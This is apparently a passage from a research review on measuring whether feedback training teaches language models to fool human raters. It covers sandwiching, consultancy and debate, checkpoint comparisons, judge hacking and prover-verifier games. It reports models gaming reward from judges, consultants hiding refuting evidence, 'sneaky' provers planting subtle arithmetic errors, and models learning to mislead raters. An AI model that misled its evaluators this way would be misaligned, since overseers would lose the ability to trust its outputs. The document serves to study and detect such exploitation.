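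A study that plants errors in half its outputs will therefore probably overstate how many errors raters catch in ordinary work. Keeping the share realistic requires many more judgments. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, raters need to judge 2,000 outputs to see 100 of them. Telling raters how they did also changes what the study measures. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Some of the gain may come from practice, and some may come from learning that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

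The prevalence effect can also look like exploitation. If training makes a model more accurate, raters who see only the new model see fewer errors and may check less carefully, so the false positive rate rises even if the remaining errors are no more convincing. The mixed session described earlier guards against this too, because raters see the same overall share of errors while judging both models.

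### When planted errors can reveal exploitation

Planted errors show what kinds of error a rater tends to miss. In Litvak's test, every AI reviewer missed the same seven errors, and at least one reviewer caught each of the other 93. All seven were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Human raters may also tend to miss omissions, but they could do so even if no one had trained a model on their feedback. To show exploitation, researchers have to find that training shifted the model's own errors toward the kinds that raters miss.

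Suppose raters catch 20% of planted omissions and 70% of planted miscalculations. Experts then sort the model's own errors on the same questions into these two types. The table gives two possible results of training.

| | Omissions | Miscalculations | Errors raters would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 70 | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| After training: miscalculations removed | 30 | 10 | 27 of 40 (68%) |
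| After training: errors moved to omissions | 70 | 30 | 65 of 100 (65%) |

The share of errors that raters would miss rises by a similar amount in both cases. In the first, training corrected most of the miscalculations but not the omissions, so raters would miss fewer errors in total. In the second, the model makes as many errors as before, but more of them are the kind raters overlook, which is the pattern exploitation would produce.

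These predictions assume that raters catch the model's omissions as often as the planted ones. A trained model might write around a gap more smoothly than a researcher who deletes a sentence, so raters also need to judge the model's own errors from before and after training.

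## Sandwiching: non-expert raters checked against experts

In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model with more relevant knowledge than they have, and experts then check the result. Unlike experiments with planted errors, which use flaws that researchers chose, sandwiching tests people on the model's own mistakes, on questions they can't reliably answer themselves. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

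### Three roles and two loops

The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, which gives the design its name.

- The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires.
- The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably use it to give good answers.
- The experts can judge the model's work reliably, given the working conditions described earlier for panels. They take no part until the non-experts have finished.

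Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training try to make it give only sound advice, but they are not allowed to consult clinicians or the medical literature. They might accept only advice that the model gives consistently and supports with plausible evidence. Once the participants are satisfied, clinicians examine the result.

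These attempts form the inner loop. The non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then compare it with a model they supervised. In the outer loop, researchers change the method of supervision and run the inner loop again. They stop once they can judge whether any method of that kind works and, if none does, how frequent and serious the failures would be. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, because nobody could check their work if the model knew more than every expert.

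The experts take no part in the inner loop, so they can serve as a held-out panel for detecting exploitation. In an example with invented numbers, both groups judge 100 answers from each of three versions of a model.

| Training on non-experts' verdicts | Experts accept | Non-experts accept | Wrong answers that non-experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 55 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Light | 60 | 60 | 12 of 40 (30%) |
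| Heavy | 60 | 72 | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Non-experts approved more answers with each increase in training. Light training improved the answers, as the experts confirmed. After heavier training, non-experts approved 12 more answers, but the number of correct answers did not rise. Researchers therefore need to track both groups' verdicts as the model becomes more persuasive.

### People working with an unreliable assistant

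Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. Because the participants' verdicts never changed the model, it couldn't learn to exploit them. The experiment tested whether people can get good answers from a model they can't fully trust.

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained with RLHF. One group answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school, university and professional subjects. Another group had five minutes for each QuALITY reading question, too little time to read the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

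| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People were more accurate with the assistant than without it, and beat the model's best result alone by about 10 points. They also became more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54%, slightly below their accuracy, to 80%, slightly above it. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and concluded that the method wasn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

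The results come from only eight people. Each task began with five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beat the model. The exclusions fit the design, which requires people who know less than the model, but they also made it harder to observe cases where the assistant didn't help. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which real raters usually don't. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

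### Consultants that argue an assigned side

People who work with a helpful assistant get little practice dealing with one that tries to persuade them of something false. Researchers can create that situation with consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer the experimenters assign to it. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the rater has to decide whether to accept it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had human raters answer two-option QuALITY questions about stories the raters couldn't read. A model acting as a consultant could read the story and argued over three rounds. It could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The study compared this consultancy with debate, in which two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. Human raters were right 60% of the time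 with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate.

The researchers then made the consultants more persuasive. The consultants wrote several versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo selected the one most likely to convince a judge. As the number of versions grew, consultants won more often and the judge's accuracy fell. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge here, so the trend was not measured directly in people.

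Simple arithmetic explains how both can happen. Let H be the judges' hit rate and F their false positive rate, as before. Since the consultant is right half the time:

consultant's win rate = (H + F) / 2

judge's accuracy = (1 + H − F) / 2

If H rises from 80% to 85% and F from 30% to 50%, the consultant's win rate rises from 55% to 67.5%, while the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. Accuracy falls whenever persuasion helps wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones, so selecting the best argument has more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers.

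Some evidence also comes from human raters, who found consultants based on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 much less persuasive than the GPT-4-Turbo consultant. The raters' accuracy also depended less on whether these consultants were right or wrong. However, these raters judged different questions, and the consultants differed in more than persuasiveness.

Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every consultancy that a human rater got wrong. In 74% of them, the rater had failed to draw out key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant often quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would refute it. If a rater asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the consultant may be hiding it or there may be none to find. In only 14% of the mistaken consultancies, the rater accepted the wrong answer even though the consultant had offered no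 plausible evidence for it.

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply the missing quotation. When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, the AI judge became more accurate. Optimising for a judge's approval can therefore make the judge more or less accurate, depending on whether anyone argues the other side.

### When the model is usually right

Raters in consultancy have no reason to trust the model by default, because it is wrong half the time, but users of a real assistant usually expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated this more realistic condition in two studies by telling participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

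In the first study, 192 people, a number chosen with a power calculation, each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each person first answered unaided, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and it had correctly answered three of each participant's four. They also gave participants strategies that had seemed to help people in Bowman and colleagues' study, such as asking about specific facts first and restarting the conversation to look for contradictions. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before the chat.

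Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%), but the model alone would have scored 75%. Participants who hadn't read the opposing arguments reached 69%, significantly below the model. Those who had read them reached 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model. The arguments had no significant effect on the overall gain in accuracy, but they did help when the model's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

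The model's original answer was wrong on 192 questions, one per participant, and participants got 72 of those right. But their overall accuracy implies that they missed roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly, so they would have scored higher by always copying its original answer.

Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5's chat responses supported the right answer, although its earlier answer had been wrong. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, had used an outside source or seems to have selected the wrong option by accident. That leaves 40 of 192 cases, about 21%, in which people exposed contradictions or pieced together the right answer from the model's responses.

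For the second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. GPT-4 chose an answer to each question and argued for it, and its answers were right 75% of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI tools. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

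After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. Participants may have checked a few true statements in GPT-4's argument and taken them as support for its conclusion. The study can't separate confirmation bias from the effect of misleading search results, because it had no randomly assigned group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

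A separate group of ten people worked without AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for those who had GPT-4's answer but no list. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who always followed GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%, so heavy reliance on the model could explain why the scores of those who had its answer were clustered near that figure. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held back the best researchers, but the possibility deserves a larger test.

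### Another look at the gains from chatting

Recchia and colleagues went back to the earlier data to examine why Bowman and colleagues' participants beat their model when the later study's participants didn't. On MMLU, Bowman's participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). If careful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might have gone with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

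A rough calculation gives the accuracy this strategy could produce. If people know the answers to some four-option questions and guess the rest, their unaided accuracy of 57.2% implies that they know about 43% of the answers. If they ask the model about the other 57% and it is right on 57.2% of those, their total accuracy is 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people know exactly what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so the message counts alone don't prove that people deferred.

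The explanation fits QuALITY less well. The same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, and conversation length had no detectable relationship with accuracy. QuALITY participants could use the model to find quotations and then check them in the story. Checking against a source may remain useful with a better model, whereas the gains from combining two sets of knowledge shrink as the model's knowledge expands to include everything its users know.

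### Comparing a protocol with simple deference

A method of supervision should therefore do better than always accepting the model's answer. On a two-option question, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. If the model is right on a share m of questions, people's accuracy is:

A = mH + (1 − m)(1 − F)

Someone who always defers has H = F = 100%, and so an accuracy of m. To beat that, people have to correct more of the model's mistakes than they introduce by rejecting its right answers:

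(1 − m)(1 − F) > m(1 − H)

Raters must reject wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate at which they reject right ones if the model is right 75% of the time, and at more than 19 times the rate if it is right 95% of the time. In the table, raters accept 88% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. These rates are invented, but they give the same 78% accuracy that Khan and colleagues found in consultancy.

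| How often the model is right | Accuracy with people's judgement | Accuracy with simple deference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 50% |
| 75% | 83% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

The same judgement looks impressive when the model is right half the time but does harm when it is right 95% of the time. People who knew that the model was nearly always right would probably reject fewer of its answers, and so come closer to deferring to it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a supervision protocol had beaten consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

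A rater who always defers to a very accurate model will have high overall accuracy but catch none of the model's errors, so researchers need to report results separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing from a consultant. Its accuracy rose when the consultant was correct and fell sharply when the consultant was confidently wrong. The average therefore depends on how many consultants of each kind a study includes. The results on wrong answers matter most for measuring exploitation because they give the false positive rate.

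### Asking non-experts smaller questions

More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the non-expert's task easier. The non-expert user wants a website but can't write a professional specification for it. An AI system divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses each reply to revise the remaining questions, and a second model writes the specification. The specification's score is the share of the user's intended requirements that it meets.

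With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the new method scored 0.554, which is 54% higher than the 0.359 scored after an ordinary chat. However, it is only 19% higher than the 0.464 that Gemini's own coding tool scored without asking the user anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new method scored 0.618, only slightly above the 0.597 that Claude Code scored without asking any questions.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning model on user feedback alone, penalising it whenever a user replied "don't care". Independent scores for the finished documents rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536 with the writer used in training and from 0.616 to 0.629 with GPT-5. This comes closer to a test of exploitation than Bowman and colleagues' experiment, because the non-expert's replies supplied the reward and a separate judge checked the result. The reward and the overall score improved together, so there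 was no general sign of exploitation. With the writer used in training, though, scores fell for two of the three document sections left out of training. The changes are small and may be noise.

The evidence about people is limited, because language models played nearly all the users and did most of the judging. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that breaking up a task helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and that experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how much weight a particular experiment deserves.

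### Persuasion on instruction and persuasion from feedback

Consultancy is limited as evidence of exploitation in the same way as the experiments on advisers with a hidden objective, because a model told to argue a false side hasn't learned from feedback to mislead. Khan and colleagues' selection method resembles training in that it favours whatever a judge is likely to approve, but their consultant could never improve its chances by switching to the right answer. A model in ordinary training can, and if true answers are easier to defend, training may teach it to give more of them. The experiment shows how convincing false arguments can become, but not whether feedback would lead a model to make them.

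In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 did choose its own answers but was not trained on the participants' verdicts. They mention a stricter version that Roger proposed in 2024, in which a model picks an answer, argues for it and is rewarded according to how strongly an evaluator believes it. If experts checked the model's answers before and after this training, researchers could see whether the evaluator believed the model more because its answers had improved or because its mistakes had become more convincing.

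## Comparing a model before and after training

To show that training on feedback made raters miss more errors, researchers compare a model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development. Comparing it with a different model wouldn't isolate the effect of the feedback training, because two models usually differ in size, training text and much else.

### The protocol

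1. Save one checkpoint just before training on feedback begins and another when it ends.
2. Have both checkpoints answer the same questions, which neither has seen in training, and get a gold label for every answer.
3. Divide the answers among raters at random, so that each rater judges a mix from both checkpoints but never sees a question twice.
4. Don't tell raters which checkpoint wrote an answer.
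5. Record how much effort raters put into each answer, such as the time they spend and the checks they run.
6. Compare the false positive rates on questions that both checkpoints got wrong, and report correctness, approval and the hit rate alongside them.

The starting checkpoint should come after the stage in which the model imitates good answers. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small models before training, after the imitation stage and after preference training. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness with 817 questions, fell by an average of 25%, mostly in the imitation stage. Comparing only the original and finished models would have made preference training look responsible for the whole decline. The test also involved no raters, so it didn't measure whether people would notice the new errors. A model can become less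 truthful while its errors become easier to catch.

Wen and colleagues followed this protocol closely. They showed each rater a question only once because having already worked through a story or a programming problem makes a second answer easier to evaluate. To get more matched pairs, they drew 200 of their 250 questions from those that both checkpoints got right or both got wrong, then reweighted the results to estimate overall correctness and approval.

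Each rater judged answers from both checkpoints, so the researchers could rule out that a few easily misled raters had produced the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. Raters had not become careless either, since they spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 seconds before training, and wrote slightly more tests. Chandna and colleagues object to how the models were trained, not to how people rated the answers.

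### How fixing obvious errors raises the false positive rate

Even with random assignment, the false positive rate can rise when no answer has become more convincing. Suppose a model makes 30 obvious errors, of which raters accept 10%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they accept 60%. Training then corrects 25 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. On average, raters accept 15 of the 50 errors before training and 12.5 of the remaining 25 afterward, so the false positive rate rises from 30% to 50%.

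| | Obvious errors (accepted) | Subtle errors (accepted) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 (3) | 20 (12) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| After training | 5 (0.5) | 20 (12) | 12.5 of 25 (50%) |

The rate rises by 20 points, although raters now accept fewer wrong answers in total. This composition effect occurs because the remaining errors are mostly subtle ones that raters were already missing.

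Random assignment doesn't prevent this because training affects which answers are wrong. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* describes the same problem in psychology. If a treatment affects people's attention and researchers exclude everyone who fails an attention check, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. A model's wrong answers are likewise a subgroup defined by something that happened after randomisation. Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey (2014), in *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, warn that clinical trials run a high risk of bias when they compare such subgroups.

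The remedy is to calculate both rates on the matched subset, the questions that both checkpoints got wrong. In the example, these are the 5 obvious and 20 subtle errors that remain after training. Raters accepted 12.5 of these 25 both before and after training, so the rate stays at 50% and the apparent rise disappears.

Clinical researchers call a similar idea a principal stratum. For example, they might want to compare two treatments among people who would complete either one. Each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers need untestable assumptions to decide who belongs in the group, as *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* explains. Two checkpoints can answer the same question, so researchers can see directly which questions belong in the group.

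When a study reports only the overall rate, readers can still work out how much of a rise the composition effect could explain. If training only corrects errors, raters can't accept more wrong answers than before. Let F be the false positive rate before training, and let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of answers that are wrong before and after. The new rate can then be at most:

F × w₀ / w₁

In the example, the limit is 30% × 50/25, or 60%. The model would reach it if training corrected only errors that raters had already caught. A higher rate means that some wrong answers became more convincing or raters became more lenient.

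### What the matched subset can miss

Two wrong answers to the same question may be wrong in different ways. A program might crash on most inputs before training and fail only on very long ones afterwards. Both versions are wrong, so the question stays in the matched subset, but raters accept the later version more often because it is nearly right, which is the composition effect within a single answer. When a question has only two options, as in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, both checkpoints must have chosen the same wrong option, so only their arguments can differ.

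Researchers can check for partial improvement by recording how wrong each answer is, for example by measuring the share of tests a program passes. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the tests and fooled its rater, while the untrained model's program passed none. Partial improvement might explain that case. In another example, the trained model's program also passed 26.8% and fooled its rater, but the untrained model's program had passed 58.3%, so the program became more convincing while getting worse.

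Researchers can sort statements in prose by type and measure how much harm each type does. Liang and colleagues did this in their simulated shop and found that paltering did more harm after RLHF. Weasel words became less misleading (p < 0.01), and the harm from empty rhetoric did not detectably change (p = 0.60). An average over all types would have hidden these differences.

The matched subset also excludes questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, although persuasive new errors may be the clearest cases of harm. Researchers should therefore report how often raters accept these new errors, even though there are no earlier errors on the same questions to compare them with.

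### How style gives the model away

Blinding means not telling raters which checkpoint wrote an answer, since they may check an answer less carefully if they know it comes from the newer model. As with expert panels, removing the label may not be enough, because a rater who has seen a few dozen answers may start to recognise the trained model's style.

The differences are large enough for software to detect. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text. One distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7b from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. On the harder task of telling four different models apart, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the models had to write one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they had to avoid formatting. It stayed above 90% even after another model had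 rephrased or translated the texts. The classifiers learned from about 10,000 texts per model, so raters probably recognise much less.

These results suggest that cleaning up the text can't guarantee blinding. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has models judge one another's answers, removes formatting and stylistic markers where possible, and shuffles the answers separately for each judge. Shuffling is always sensible, but removing style is riskier in a study of exploitation, because a confident tone or a tidy layout may be how the trained model wins approval. The main comparison should leave the text as users would see it. A second comparison with plainly rewritten answers can then show how much of the effect comes from style.

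Researchers can also test whether the blinding worked by asking raters, at the end of the study, to guess which checkpoint wrote each answer. Medical trials can ask patients to guess their treatment, but most never measure whether blinding worked, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. One common measure is Bang's index, which *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* defines as the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect ones. The index is 0 when raters guess at chance and 1 when every guess is correct.

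Researchers need to calculate the index separately for each checkpoint. Suppose raters guess "trained" for 80% of the trained model's answers. The index for those answers is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, which looks like a failure of blinding. If raters also guess "trained" for 80% of the untrained model's answers, the index for that checkpoint is −0.6, and they just tend to guess "trained" whichever model wrote the answer. If they instead guess "untrained" for 80% of the untrained model's answers, the index is 0.6 for both checkpoints, and raters can tell them apart. Their verdicts may still be unaffected, but researchers can no longer rule out that expectations influenced them.

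### Control arms

Training can change a model in ways unrelated to raters' weaknesses. For instance, answers may become longer or more fluent whatever the reward. Researchers can separate these changes from the effect of rewarding approval by training control copies of the starting checkpoint on something other than approval, for the same number of steps. The table gives invented false positive rates on questions that all four versions got wrong.

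| Version of the model | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| After training on unrelated feedback | 33% |
| After training on the true reward | 38% |
| After training on raters' feedback | 50% |

Researchers can create the unrelated feedback by shuffling raters' verdicts among the answers before training the reward model. The reward then no longer depends on what raters approve, but the procedure is otherwise the same, so the 3-point rise is a side effect of the procedure. The true reward is given only for correct answers, as judged by an answer key or a full test suite. It raises the rate by 8 points, so rewarding approval might explain the other 12 of the 20 points.

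That subtraction can mislead, because training on the true reward has its own side effects. Wen and colleagues included an arm trained on the true reward and had people judge its answers to 160 of their questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did with the ordinary reward. They conclude that flaws in the ordinary reward had led the model to exploit human weaknesses. In the reading task, however, the true reward depended only on the chosen option and did nothing to improve the argument for it. The arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to answer "unsure", which didn't count as acceptance. The gap in false positive rates between the two arms may therefore partly reflect weak arguments in the control arm.

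A true-reward arm also shows whether the model could have improved. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with other language models as judges. The reward was a judge's confidence that an answer was correct, and the judge couldn't see the answer key. Wang tested 12 pairings of model and judge. Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points.

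Wang then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). Since the same procedure could improve this model, its flat accuracy under the judges came from their reward. The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which may be no gain, so its flat accuracy under the judges is not evidence that their reward had diverted it from learning mathematics.

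Accuracy also depends on whether the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities or always takes the most probable one. After 50 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always took the most probable token. Training had mostly concentrated the model on answers it already favoured. A study of exploitation therefore needs gold labels for the same answers that raters judge, not a benchmark score obtained with different sampling settings.

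### Several checkpoints along one run

Researchers can see when approval and quality began to diverge by testing checkpoints saved at regular intervals during training, instead of making a single comparison. The results show whether the false positive rate rises steadily, jumps late, or starts to climb only after the model has stopped improving. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training. A steady rise across many checkpoints is also harder to attribute to chance than a difference between two.

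Wang tracked the false positive rate throughout training. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 27% to 86% for the smaller model and from 36% to 78% for the larger one. Wang didn't use a matched subset, but the formula for the composition effect allows a rough check. The smaller model's share of wrong answers fell from 76% to a low of 61% during training, so correcting errors could have raised the rate to at most about 33%. The larger model's share fell from 49% to 26%, which gives a limit of about 68%. The composition effect could therefore explain only a small part of the smaller model's rise, and much but not all of the larger model's.

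Runs with the same settings can also differ a lot. Wang paired the larger model with a 7-billion-parameter judge four times. In three runs, the false positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after 51, 88 and 90 steps. In the fourth, it hadn't risen that far by step 150. A study with hundreds of raters but only one training run can give a precise estimate for that run but little evidence of what the same training would usually do.

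These judges were language models, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about people. It does show what several checkpoints and a control arm add to a before-and-after comparison, though they would be too expensive for most studies with human judges.

### Mathematics solutions judged in 45 seconds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used human raters in a design with several checkpoints. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and studied how easily people could check the solutions.

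In one arm, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Raters judged solutions from the starting model and from checkpoints after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The model became much better at mathematics, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and were eventually largely unintelligible. Raters judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. The raters' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

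This model's training had not rewarded persuasion, so a rise in raters' mistakes doesn't prove exploitation. The reported accuracy also counts rejecting a correct solution as a mistake. Raters had to judge the whole solution, while the automatic grader checked only the final answer, so a rater who rejected an unintelligible solution with a correct answer may have been counted as mistaken without being persuaded of anything.

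The paper's main method aims to keep solutions easy to check. It repeats these steps over several rounds:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict which solutions are correct.
2. Train a large model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
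3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, then train both models afresh from their starting points.

In the main configuration, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

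People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. An early sneaky solution to a lemonade problem rambled about the meaning of the word and the seller's relatives. A later one divided 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons needed from three to four. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error and gave a final answer of $100 per person instead of $75.

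The evidence for the two roles differs greatly in quality. For the helpful role and the correctness-only arm, 75 people judged solutions in random order, with 45 seconds for each. Each person saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from every checkpoint, which prevents a better model from making raters look more accurate by giving them more correct solutions. Raters worked for at most four hours each and never learned whether their verdicts were correct. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

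The sneaky result comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so a fall in accuracy could reflect fatigue as well as subtler errors in the solutions. Practice would have raised accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the main study avoids it by using a random order.

The same pilot included the arm closest to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. In each round, training continued until the prover was right less than 20% of the time. Human accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. With ten raters and a fixed order, this is weak evidence either way, but it gives no sign that tricks learned against a small verifier became steadily better at fooling people.

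Style could also have revealed whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the two apart. It was almost perfectly accurate by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last. While the difference in style lasted, a verifier could learn to recognise the role instead of finding the error. This is a good reason not to tell raters the right answer after each judgement, since they could learn to do the same.

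In a follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to remove the loss of accuracy. They put the loss in the original experiment at about 20 points, from 80% for the model trained only for correctness to 60%. They use a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator that rewrites its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. With much smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the older method reached only 22.3%, though they note that it may have scored lower because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

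Kim and Lee ran no human experiment, so they can't say whether people find the translations easier to check. But their setup would suit such an experiment, because the translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. Raters could judge nearly the same wrong answers before and after translation, with almost no composition effect to correct for.

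## A disputed case: the 2024 study of misleading answers and its re-run

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known before-and-after comparison with human raters. Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, by instructing them to deceive, fine-tuning them on harmful behaviour or using rewards that invited cheating. Wen's team tested whether a model would learn to mislead people under "a standard RLHF pipeline", without anyone steering it that way. They reported that it did, and called this U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended"). Chandna and colleagues later examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard.

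### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a program for an APPS problem. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs. They then trained the fine-tuned models in three setups with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm also used in the shopping experiment.

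| Setup | What training rewarded | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | Answers and arguments that people would probably accept | 8,525 human judgements from the debate and consultancy experiments by Khan and colleagues |
| Reading, general reward | Replies that people would probably prefer | 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies |
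| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests for the problem | A rule based on how raters behaved in a pilot study |

The team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they wrote a rule instead. They counted a test as easy if many of the starting model's programs passed it. The rule's verdicts correlated with those of the study's raters at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between the full test suite and the raters.

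The rule therefore imitated these raters fairly well, but the training used no human verdicts on programs. The programming setup shows what a model learns from a shallow check similar to the ones people make. Extending the result to RLHF requires assuming that a reward model trained on human verdicts would have the same weakness.

### 250 questions for each comparison

Wen and colleagues had people judge both models' answers to 250 questions per dataset, which took about 150 hours. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. They could read the full story and had three minutes per answer. The ten raters for programming were mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

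Of the 200 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, about half were right and half were wrong. The team calculated the false positive rate on the matched subset, so the rate is based on about 100 questions per comparison.

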